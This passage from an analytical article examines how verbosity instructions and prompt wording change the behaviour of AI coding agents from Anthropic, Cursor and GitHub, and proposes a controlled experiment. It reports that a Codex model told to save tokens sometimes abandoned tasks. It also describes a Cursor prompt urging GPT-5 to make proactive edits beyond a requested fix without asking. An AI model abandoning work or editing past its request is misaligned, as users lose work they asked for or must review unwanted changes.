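Anthropic's test of its verbosity instruction comes closest to a controlled measurement. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks before the release and found no harm. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

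Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or give a margin of error. A small drop on one test out of several could be due to chance, though a drop on two models makes that less likely. Readers also can't tell from the score whether the agent read less, edited differently or reasoned worse.

One possible explanation is that the model does some of its planning in the text between tool calls, and a 25-word limit leaves little room for that. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems". When Zeng and colleagues turned off Kimi K3's reasoning, the model wrote far more visible text and seemed to interpret results there instead.

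A model could also take a limit on words as a sign that it should do less work. When Cursor told OpenAI's Codex model to save tokens, the model became less willing to attempt ambitious tasks or large-scale exploration, and it sometimes gave up on the grounds that continuing wasn't worth the tokens. That instruction covered all tokens, not just messages, so it was closer to a request for low effort. Still, the example suggests that wording matters, and that "keep your final message short" is less likely to discourage a model from reading code than "don't waste tokens".

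Usage logs from the four days would be a poor substitute for a test of the verbosity instruction, because other changes arrived on the same day, 16 April. Opus 4.7 and its new xhigh effort level launched then, and that day's release also fixed a fault that had caused the model to reread files it had just edited. The logs might therefore show fewer reads after 16 April even if the instruction had no effect.

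### How Cursor tuned GPT-5

Cursor tested GPT-5 before the model's launch in 2025. According to OpenAI's guide to the model, GPT-5 interrupted users with long status updates and summaries, but its code was so terse that it was hard to read, often with single-letter variable names.

Cursor set the verbosity parameter to low, which shortened the messages, and used a prompt to request high verbosity in code and coding tools. In the same prompt, it asked for clear names, comments where needed and straightforward control flow. According to OpenAI, this produced concise updates and much more readable code changes. It probably also made the edits longer without changing what the code did.

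Cursor separately changed its prompt to reduce excess searching. The prompt for older models told them to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. On small tasks, this wording led GPT-5 to search repeatedly when it already had enough information. Cursor softened the language and removed "maximize" from the name of that part of the prompt, and it saw fewer unnecessary tool calls. The prompt still told the model to gather more information if it wasn't confident that an edit fully met the request.

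In another prompt, Cursor encouraged GPT-5 to make wider edits. It told the model that its changes could be "quite proactive" because the user could always reject them, and that it should almost never ask whether to go ahead with a plan. Cursor wanted fewer interruptions, and showing each change as a proposal limits the harm from unwanted edits. But a user who had asked only for a bug fix would have more changes to review, some of which could go beyond the request.

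This is OpenAI's account of a customer's experience with OpenAI's new model, and it doesn't include counts of searches, files read or lines changed. It is useful mainly as an example of separate controls for messages, code and searching. Cursor also changed the prompt, so we can't tell how much the verbosity parameter affected any of them.

### A test of verbosity alone

None of these companies reports how changing verbosity alone affected the number of tool calls, files read or lines edited. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes controlled tests of a related change, shortening the text that tools returned to its Copilot agent. When the shortened text left out details that mattered, the agent sometimes reopened the full output or ran the command again. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer, but the agent completed about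 as many of them.

Those tests don't measure verbosity, because they changed only what the model read. They do show why it is useful to count actions over a whole task. Shorter messages could likewise save a few hundred tokens but lead to extra steps that use more, if the model has to work out again what it would otherwise have written down.

GitHub also found that shortening a prompt can change how agents behave. A rewrite that halved one set of instructions turned cautious advice about running agents in parallel into a fixed rule, and some agents began to run one after another. This change showed up in an experiment with real users but not in offline tests. Anthropic's early tests of its verbosity instruction similarly failed to reveal a problem.

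The simplest experiment would run one model in one harness on the same tasks at medium effort, changing only the verbosity parameter. GPT-5.6 would be suitable because it has separate settings for effort and verbosity. Researchers should run each task several times at low, medium and high verbosity, in random order. They would record tool calls, distinct files read, test runs and task success, and compare each final change with a known smallest fix. They should count edited lines with and without comments.

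An experiment the size of Badertdinov and Golubev's, with 110 tasks and two runs per effort level, would usually detect a change of about 2.5 exploration actions per run if results varied as much as theirs did. That is 14% of Opus 4.8's average at medium effort.

A second version could leave the parameter unchanged and add Anthropic's word limits to the prompt in half of the runs. If only the prompt reduced how much the agent read, the likely cause would be how the model interprets the instruction. If the parameter and the prompt both reduced it, writing less would itself seem to lead the agent to explore less.
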